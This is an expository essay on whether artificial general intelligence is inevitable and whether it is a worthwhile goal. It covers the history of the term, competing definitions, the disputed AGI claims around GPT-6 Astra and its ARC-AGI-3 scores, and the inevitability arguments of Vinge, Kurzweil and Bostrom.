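# Whether Artificial General Intelligence Is Inevitable, and Whether It Is a Useful Goal

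## The dispute and how it arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Most earlier AI programs did only one job, such as playing chess. An AGI could play chess, draft a contract, and do most other mental tasks that people can learn. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build such a system, and some AI company leaders describe its arrival as certain and close. Critics reply that AGI is far off, that the term is too vague to predict when it will arrive, or that the pursuit resembles a religion and draws effort away from useful work.

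Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars of investment. He also points out that the term's meaning has changed so much that, by some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago.

### A name for an unfashionable aim

The founders of AI, who launched their project at Dartmouth College in 1956, wanted machines that could think, but researchers struggled to make progress towards that goal. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, they had much more success with programs for particular tasks, such as playing chess, diagnosing illness or driving a car, but none of these programs could work outside its own domain. By the 1990s the field was in an "AI winter", one of its periodic slumps, and the original ambition had become embarrassing. Ben Goertzel, one of the few who still pursued it,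 told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines at that time was considered "a nutcase".

Goertzel needed a name for the thing he was not supposed to talk about. As Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, tells the story, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, came up with "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the other suggestions less. (He dates the book to 2005; IBM gives 2007.)

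The futurist Ray Kurzweil already used a rival label, "strong AI", but Goertzel objected to it for two reasons. He thought its natural opposite, "weak AI", was a rude name for a program like Deep Blue, which played chess very well. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one, a separate question from what the machine can do. "General intelligence" also had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

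Goertzel, who popularized the new term, also acknowledged its weaknesses. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means. He had therefore already raised the complaint that critics now make against the companies, that AGI is ill-defined.

He later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase in a 1997 article, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. In the passage reproduced on AI Stack Exchange, Gubrud described systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could replace a human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Gubrud was writing about the dangers of future technology, whereas Goertzel's circle wanted to revive a research programme. In 2006, fifty years after Dartmouth, Goertzel and a few colleagues held a first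 gathering for people who shared that aim, according to the blog web3.lu.

Goertzel and the other pioneers fully expected machines to surpass human ability, and never saw matching it as the final goal. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

### From a fringe idea to the White House

Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, now part of Google. *Artificial general intelligence or AGI a very short history* (2024) describes him as "apparently" the key person who brought the old ambition into the newly successful branch of AI, which combined neural networks with graphics chips and a lot of data. The account is unfriendly and attributes much of the term's appeal to marketing. OpenAI gave AGI an even more prominent place, writing in its 2018 charter that AGI should benefit everyone, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

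The wider public met the idea of AGI through ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), which is a neural network, a program containing a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, the network predicts what comes next in a passage of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. After many repetitions over an enormous body of text, the system can write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that predicting text is an unusual narrow task, because doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. That is roughly why so many people saw a text predictor as a step towards AGI, though they had not seen chess engines that way.

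Developers found that they could improve these models by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters without changing the basic method. Much of the technical argument is about whether scaling alone can produce artificial general intelligence. Developers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as a bar exam, on which they score and compare systems. A high score shows that a model can do the tasks in the test. Concluding that the model also has a general ability requires a further inference, and the two sides often disagree about whether the same score supports it.

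Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it beats everyone at arithmetic but can't do anything else. Musser reports that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. This often causes confusion, since a person may welcome one and dread the other.

On 21 January 2025, President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture to build AI data centres in the United States. He was joined by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son, chairman of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Gerut (2025) reports in *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* that the partners would start with $100 billion and aimed to reach $500 billion over four years, and that Trump promised executive orders to secure enough energy for the data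 centres. Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" but was not the goal, because superintelligence would follow and solve problems that people had never expected to solve.

Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, treats the event as the moment when AGI became a political goal as well as a technical one. He also writes that Son promised AGI within Trump's term, but the words Gerut quotes contain no date.

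OpenAI has since changed how it talks about AGI. When Altman published a new set of company principles in April 2026, heise online noted that he focused less on a future AGI and more on the present and on who holds power. In September, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, it said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it speeds up his work but does nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

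### The people

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote the company's latest statement on superintelligence. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and expects AI to match the best scientists within a few years. Demis Hassabis, a Nobel Prize winner who leads Google DeepMind, is more cautious about dates than Altman or Amodei. Elon Musk heads xAI, now merged with his rocket company SpaceX, and has long predicted that superintelligent machines would leave people "like pet Labradors", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips these companies compete to buy. He resigned in November 2026 and returned less than two weeks later, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026), which also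 reports that Nvidia has put billions of dollars into AI start-ups that are its customers.

The doubters come from both industry and academia. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that scaling up language models will not produce AGI. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, has dismissed talk of AGI as talk about creating God. Margaret Mitchell is chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that language models reproduce the form of language without understanding it.

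The dispute is partly one between companies and academics. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports two explanations for this split. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt thinks that companies have made big investments that now have to pay off, which gives their leaders a motive to talk up the technology, including its dangers. Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge suggests a more innocent reason, which is that researchers who are very optimistic about present techniques will probably choose to work for companies that are betting on them. Both explanations predict the same split, so the split alone cannot show which is true, and neither explanation shows whether the optimists are wrong.

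Views on AGI also don't divide neatly between industry and academia. Hassabis runs one of the leading laboratories, and in January 2026 he called current systems "nowhere near" AGI. LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist when he told reporters that scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level intelligence. Among academics, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most decorated researchers, warn about the dangers of powerful AI.

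### Four questions

People who argue about AGI are usually arguing about at least one of the following, and often slide from one to another without noticing:

- Can AGI be built at all?
- Will it come soon?
- Must it come, whatever people decide?
- Should it be the aim of AI research?

If AGI is impossible, it is neither close nor inevitable. But showing that it is possible would not settle when it will arrive or whether it must. It could be a century away. It could be close but still optional, if the few organisations able to build it could decide not to, or it could be inevitable in the long run without being close. None of these facts would make AGI a good goal. Someone who thought it inevitable might still want researchers to spend their time on something else.

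LeCun is the clearest example of someone whose answers do not fit together in the expected way. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he told the World Economic Forum that training LLMs, or training on text only, would never get to human-level intelligence. He believes that human-level AI can be built by another method, though headlines tend to call him an "AGI sceptic". Through his new company, he wants to train systems on video so that they form a "world model", an internal picture of how events unfold that lets a machine predict the consequences of an action before taking it. He calls this approach "the next AI revolution". His objection to current methods does not commit him to a late date for human-level AI, because the date depends on how quickly his alternative works.

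Altman's answers come apart in a different place. He has said that the world is already beginning to slip past AGI towards superintelligence, which is about as strong a "soon" as anyone could give. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, he and Brockman call it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. But they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the most striking line in their essay, a commitment that OpenAI would sooner "never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future to get it. Nobody can sensibly prefer "never" unless "never" is an option. So Altman holds that the technology is near and that people should press on with it, and also that they could refuse its most powerful form. (Whether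 they would refuse is another matter. One company's stated willingness to stop is weak evidence about what its competitors would do, and the two men ask every other leading laboratory to make the same commitment.)

Mitchell objects to AGI as a goal. In the spring of 2023, the researcher Talia Ringer proposed that a large group write a critique of AGI together. The resulting paper, which had more than a dozen authors including Mitchell, urged the field to stop treating AGI as its "north star". Mitchell told Hendrix that the term has no very concrete meaning and that people in power use it as a flattering name for whatever they already wanted to build. She had previously worked at a company that made assistive technology, where the goal was simply to help people, and she complains that the race for AGI pushes aside the careful thinking such work needs. An agreed definition would address her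 complaint about vagueness but not the one about priorities, which applies equally whether AGI is near or distant.

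## What counts as artificial general intelligence

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of AGI, though several groups have written careful ones. Some definitions require only that a system can do many kinds of task, while others also require a certain level of skill. Still others are based on whether the system could do most paid work, how it would score on psychological tests designed for people, or how quickly it learns something new. A system can meet one definition and fall far short of another, so two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

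None of these definitions requires a machine to be conscious. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, argue that a definition should cover what a system can do and leave aside how it does it, partly because scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine. (Legg, who suggested the name AGI, is among the authors.)

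### Generality and level of ability

In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas uses two examples to show that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator has superhuman ability but no generality, while the first large language models were barely articulate, but users could ask them for almost anything.

Agüera y Arcas thinks generality is the property that matters for AGI. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, published an essay claiming that AGI was already here. That year's models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, could discuss a wide range of topics in several languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up a new task from a few examples. Developers had not directly trained them to do many of these things. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. But human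 reasoning can survive the loss of language. Patients who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. He answers that LLMs do not separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but do not think it is enough. A model that will attempt any piece of code or mathematics, and often gets it wrong, is general in a way that is not much use to anyone. They therefore rate systems on both dimensions, with these placements as of September 2023:

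| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or a little better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
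| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for writing English is people who are literate and fluent in it. To earn a rating, a system must perform at that level on *most* non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. ChatGPT was only "Emerging" in 2023 because, although it wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, it was worse at mathematics and at getting facts right.

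Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches most older uses of the term, including Legg's own. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the same threshold, roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and adds that the first system to reach it will be superhuman at many of those tasks, because current models already are.

The scheme lacks a list of tasks and a pass mark. Its designers expect the eventual pass mark to be very high but below 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. Until the list and pass mark exist, a critic can show that a system is *not* a Competent AGI by finding things that people can typically do and it cannot, but nobody can certify that a system is one. The scheme also divides breadth into only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*,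 propose five degrees of generality instead, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these degrees depend on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at ...". This standard is demanding because a system must work largely by itself and outperform people, not just match them, at most of what they are paid to do. Morris and colleagues place it at the Virtuoso level, three levels above the standard in the 2023 essay. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* used a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention autonomy or work.

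An economic definition has the advantage that economists already measure the value of work. But Morris and colleagues point out that emotional intelligence and artistic creativity may have no clear price. They add that a system only produces economic value once somebody uses it, so a machine that could do every office job would not qualify if the law barred it from offices. They instead classify systems by what they could do, whether or not anyone deploys them.

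Profit is an even worse measure of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly proposed treating $100 billion in profit as the mark of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

The charter does not say whether "work" includes physical work. Morris and colleagues suspect not, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, and they leave physical tasks out of their own requirements. Marcus takes a different view. In 2022 he proposed five tests for AGI, and one of them is working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which a system without a robot body cannot even attempt. (The others are understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form.)

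### Human ability tests

Psychologists have been measuring general intelligence in people for over a century, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds it surprising that the AI debate has mostly ignored them. Hendrycks and colleagues, who are an exception, call a system AGI if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test results correlate. The researchers take ten broad abilities from the theory, weight each at 10%, and adapt human tests to measure them. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

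| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

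GPT-5's uneven scores are an example of what researchers call "jagged" AI. The model got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. The storage tests cover tasks that people find easy, such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation or the ending of a story that a friend showed them yesterday. Users work around the gap by pasting everything relevant into the prompt, which substitutes working memory for long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality, which breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

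They also acknowledge weaknesses in their score. They chose equal weights, but other weightings could be reasonable. A system could score 90% and still be severely impaired by amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total. A score of 100% means mastery of everything tested, and presumably many well-educated adults would fall short of it.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a similar approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They list ten faculties, including attention, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition, and would compare each system's scores with the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. This would provide the robust comparison with human performance that earlier tests lack. But their published profiles describe hypothetical systems, because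 good tests for several of the faculties do not exist yet.

### Efficiency at learning

In 2019, François Chollet, the researcher who designed the ARC series of tests, proposed measuring a machine's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills. He argued that a high score demonstrates a skill, which a developer can give a system by using enough training data. Similarly, if two students get the same exam mark, one after a weekend of study and the other after ten years of drilling on past papers, most people would say the first student was cleverer.

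ARC Prize, which runs the tests, accordingly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Joscha Bach, another early member of the AGI community, went further, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than a person despite being more compact and being trained on far less text than a person reads. Today's models are trained on a large part of the internet.

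### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman called it the beginning of the AGI era, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). When journalists asked whether the model could herald AGI, he was a little more careful, saying, "I think it might be about this model."

Three days later Huang posted "AGI has arrived." Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts the exchange and sides partly with Huang. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, had published its own definition in August 2025, based on self-learning, collaboration and tool-building, with four stages. It judges that Astra just about reaches the lowest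 stage, in which a system works within a specific domain under close supervision. (Forrester sells advice on how to prepare for this, so it has some interest in the answer.)

The definitions above give quite different results for the same model.

GPT-4 and Astra both count as artificial general intelligence if generality is the only criterion, so that criterion gives no reason to date the start of a new era to September 2026.

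On the levels scheme, Astra is at least an Emerging AGI, but whether it is a Competent one cannot be judged until someone settles the tasks and the pass mark. A Competent rating is plausible. Mathematics was a weakness of 2023 models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The same page claims that Astra leads other models in software engineering, science and professional work. However, a model can lead the others without matching the median skilled adult, and the scheme also requires the ability to learn new skills. Forrester found that Astra learns within a session but that "the learning dies with the run".

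Whether Astra meets the charter's definition cannot be determined either, though the limited evidence suggests it does not. Nobody has compared Astra with people across most paid work. According to International Business Times, OpenAI itself described the model as a step closer to agents that do complex work on their own, which is some way short of "highly autonomous". The case that Astra qualifies is even weaker if physical work counts.

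Astra almost certainly fails the psychometric definition, although it has no official score. In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their framework listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, still used the scores from the original paper. The framework requires full marks in every area, including long-term memory storage. If Forrester is right that Astra keeps nothing from one run to the next, its total cannot exceed 90% however well it does on the rest. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concluded that the 2025 systems also failed, because the definition requires parity across the whole profile and theirs was uneven.

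Earlier in 2026, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, R&D World reports, but he set a low bar. An agent would qualify by building an app that went viral, was briefly worth a billion dollars, and then faded. By that standard AGI predates Astra, so his September post either announced something that had already happened or relied on another definition that he did not give. The standard is also strange, because a single hit app takes luck and good timing as well as ability, and it would not show how the agent handles the rest of human work.

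In the same interview Huang put the odds that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at "0%". People built Nvidia, so a company with 100,000 capable employees has at least some chance of building something like it. If 100,000 agents have none, then an agent is not yet a substitute for an employee, and such a substitute is close to what the charter means by AGI. This holds even though no single person could build Nvidia and *From AGI to ASI* reserves outperforming large groups of experts for superintelligence, because Huang was talking about 100,000 agents rather than a single agent.

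### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The efficiency definition comes with a test, ARC-AGI-3, and Astra's result on it was the most widely quoted evidence for the "AGI era". The test is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to get there. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and confirmed that people can solve all of them. According to Forrester, leading models before Astra had scored about 1%.

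Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves, and controls what it can remember between moves.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model. The model can write notes to itself and choose which ones to carry forward, but it loses any reasoning it leaves out of them. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and when the record of play grows too long, it condenses ("compacts") the earlier part so that the model can keep using it.

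Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. OpenAI lets users set how much reasoning Astra does before it acts. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000, because a model that retains its earlier work does not have to redo it.

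OpenAI had been making this complaint since the summer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With retained reasoning and compaction, the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six. So some of the dramatic jump at Astra's launch came from the change of harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. (TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake.)

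The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all played under the same conditions. The 99.9% score is a better guide to what Astra can do as a product. Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems, including their built-in tools, because users never use the model without them. They admit that this makes a model appear to become more intelligent when somebody improves its harness, even though the model itself has not changed. In this case, the harness arguably makes the contest fairer, because it lets the model retain its reasoning from one move to the next, as the human players could. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and it now publishes both scores.

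Even on the more generous score, ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. The model learned the games efficiently. In the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline was the median for people who completed the level, excluding those who gave up. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and says it did not. But its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no random events, unlike most of ordinary life. Astra therefore passes this test of efficiency, but whether it is an AGI under the efficiency definition remains open.

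Forrester complains that critics keep raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. That may be true of some of them, but ARC Prize already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Efficiency also depends on what one counts. Astra used few actions, but its run cost $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, so Astra would match them on cost only if the test contained nearly 1,500 games, and it contains far fewer. The action count also excludes what the model consumed during training, which is what bothers Bach.

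### Whether the term is too vague

If "AGI" can refer to both GPT-4 and a machine that outperforms nearly everyone at nearly everything, "AGI is coming" may be neither true nor false. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), the critique Mitchell co-wrote, includes a table of competing definitions that supports this view. One requires a machine to beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills, while Marcus's requires only flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's.

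Much of this is ambiguity, which people can easily resolve by saying which definition of "AGI" they mean. Some vagueness remains, because phrases such as "most cognitive tasks" have no exact threshold. Vague terms can still have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but a man with no hair is bald. Similarly, a pocket calculator is not an AGI on any definition in this section, while a machine that could learn and do every job in the economy better than the best people, without supervision, would be an AGI on all of them. A prediction that such a machine will exist by 2040 is therefore true or false, even though the term is vague in other cases.

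The reply works, but it helps less than its defenders might hope, because the present argument is about the cases in between, including Astra. Baldness also varies along roughly one scale, while intelligence involves many abilities. A model can be far better than a person at mathematics and far worse at remembering what happened last Tuesday. Whether it is more or less intelligent *overall* depends on how much weight each ability gets, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their weights are only one option. If the first system to reach the human median on most tasks will already be superhuman at many of them, as *From AGI to ASI* expects, there will be a wide range of disputed cases. The dispute has already lasted more than three years, counting from the 2023 essay that declared AGI present.

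People can still make checkable claims about AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes settling the definition before judging whether a system meets it. It finds a gap even in the psychometric definition, which does not state whether a system may wait for a prompt or must act on its own initiative. Huang's post contains nothing a critic can check. Brockman made a more checkable claim some months before Astra's release, when he told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. By AGI he meant a system that would still be jagged but could manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. A critic can test that claim by looking for ordinary computer tasks that the system cannot do.

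## What "inevitable" means and how the argument for it runs

People use "inevitable" almost as loosely as they use "AGI". Someone who calls AGI inevitable may mean only that the laws of nature allow it, that researchers will succeed if they keep trying, or that it will arrive even if most of the world tries to prevent it. Evidence for the first claim does little to support the last. Some people use the word mainly to make objections sound pointless.

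### Possible, likely or unstoppable

In August 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) reports that the participants generally agreed that a mind does not need a biological brain. They agreed only about what is possible in principle, which left nearly every other question open. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power, while others suspected the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion.

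Conditional inevitability is the claim that AGI will come if research continues and nothing stops it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a version that covers all technology. According to EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, he holds that people will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow, provided they do not give up scientific and technological development. If "nothing stops it" covers every possible obstacle, including the problem being too hard for anyone to solve, then the claim about AGI is true by definition. Bostrom's only condition is continued effort, so his claim would be false if people kept trying and still never obtained some physically possible capability.

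Strong inevitability is the claim that AGI will come whatever people decide. Vinge comes close to this claim when he writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and that progress would continue even if every government were terrified of the result. By the Singularity he meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress, so he was predicting superintelligence as well as AGI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes Altman similarly calling the future that technology would bring "unstoppable" in 2021. That is hard to reconcile with the "never build superintelligence" pledge that he and Brockman made in 2026.

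Inevitability can also be a way of speaking. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, in which all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The documents were about AI in general, not AGI. A government that starts by presenting a technology as inevitable considers how to adopt it without first asking whether it should.

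Critics can also mistake a more careful claim for a claim of inevitability. Oldenburg and Papyshev place the mathematician I. J. Good in a long line of "unavoidable" narratives about AI. But in the passage that Vinge reproduces, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but he had claimed only that it was likely. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, treats AI's future as inevitable. Yet they report that it wants an international effort to halt or strictly regulate development. Asking governments to halt development would make little sense if nobody could halt it, so the institute's position is much closer to conditional inevitability.

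### The argument and Vinge's version of it

Most arguments that AGI is coming have roughly this shape:

1. Machines can be intelligent.
2. Research will find out how to make them so.
3. Nobody will stop the research.
4. So AGI will come.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, but it is only a prediction. Strong inevitability would require the third premise to say that nobody *can* stop the research, which is a much stronger claim. For example, people will almost certainly celebrate next New Year's Eve, but they could all choose not to.

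Vinge at first asserted the conclusion with little argument. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," he wrote in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, in a passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. Fisher and Severini report that he considered the technical route unpredictable and unimportant. He did allow nuclear war as an exception, advising novelists that they would need one in between if they wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead.

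By 1993 he was arguing that research would succeed because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades and there were several ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build it directly, large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He also thought competition ruled out stopping the research, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

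The competition argument proves less than Vinge thought. If it works, it shows that no single country or company can prevent AGI by abstaining, but not that all of them together would fail. Similarly, one fishing boat can't save a fish stock by staying in harbour, but an agreement among the fleets might. AGI could therefore be inevitable for each competitor acting alone and still be optional for the whole group. Judging whether the group could reach and enforce an agreement requires evidence about treaties and past technologies, which Vinge did not examine.

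Vinge described what would happen if he was wrong about the Singularity. If the sceptics about machine minds were right, or if single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. He also said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He continued to take the alternative seriously, and Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

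### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) tried to support the second premise with a law of history. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* starts from the idea that technology is an evolutionary process that builds on itself. People use the tools from one stage to make the next, so progress speeds up. They also put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth itself grows. Each method eventually reaches its limit, but then a new one takes over and growth continues.

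Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which shows how much computing each one provided per $1,000. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. The machines used five successive technologies: mechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law, the shrinking of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019, but he expected a sixth technology to take over.

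He concluded from this and other trends that the overall pace of progress doubles every decade. A century of progress at the 2001 rate would then take only 25 years, and the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years' worth. Counting each decade at the speed it reaches by its end gives exactly 25 years (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100). With smooth doubling every ten years, it would take about 30 years, and the whole century would contain about 15,000 years of progress. The difference hardly matters, because there is no unit for measuring "a year of progress".

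Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks Kurzweil fitted the wrong curve. Growth under competition usually follows an S-curve, which is hard to tell from an exponential early on but later flattens out. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but thinks that a new curve starts where the last one flattens. He says he and Modis disagree only about when growth will level off. S-curve forecasts have also failed. Fisher and Severini point out that in 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72%, but American usage is now about 92% and still rising.

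Four successful replacements in a row are decent evidence that a fifth will come, but they don't establish a law. Kurzweil's chart gives no reason why there must always be another method to find. There is also evidence against the feedback he relies on. Fisher and Severini cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Progress can continue despite this, but only if people keep spending more on research.

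Even if the law holds and computing becomes cheap, someone still has to work out how to produce intelligence with it. Whether present methods are enough is a separate technical question.

The law also doesn't explain why people could not stop. Kurzweil usually defended the computer scientist Bill Joy's view that certain dangerous technologies were feasible, but he disagreed with Joy's proposal to give them up. When Kurzweil wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control", he was describing a time when machines are already far more intelligent than people, so this can't explain why people would be unable to stop before then. According to Fisher and Severini, he eventually traced the law back to the Big Bang and called the Singularity our "destiny". If human decisions are just part of a process that began with the universe, the argument no longer needs a premise about whether people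 will stop. But then Kurzweil has assumed strong inevitability instead of arguing for it.

### Bostrom's weaker version

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) sorts possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and "posthumanity", a condition radically different from present human life. Fisher and Severini report that, for Bostrom, posthumanity requires current trends in technology to continue indefinitely and superintelligence to be feasible. He thinks both conditions are likely but not guaranteed.

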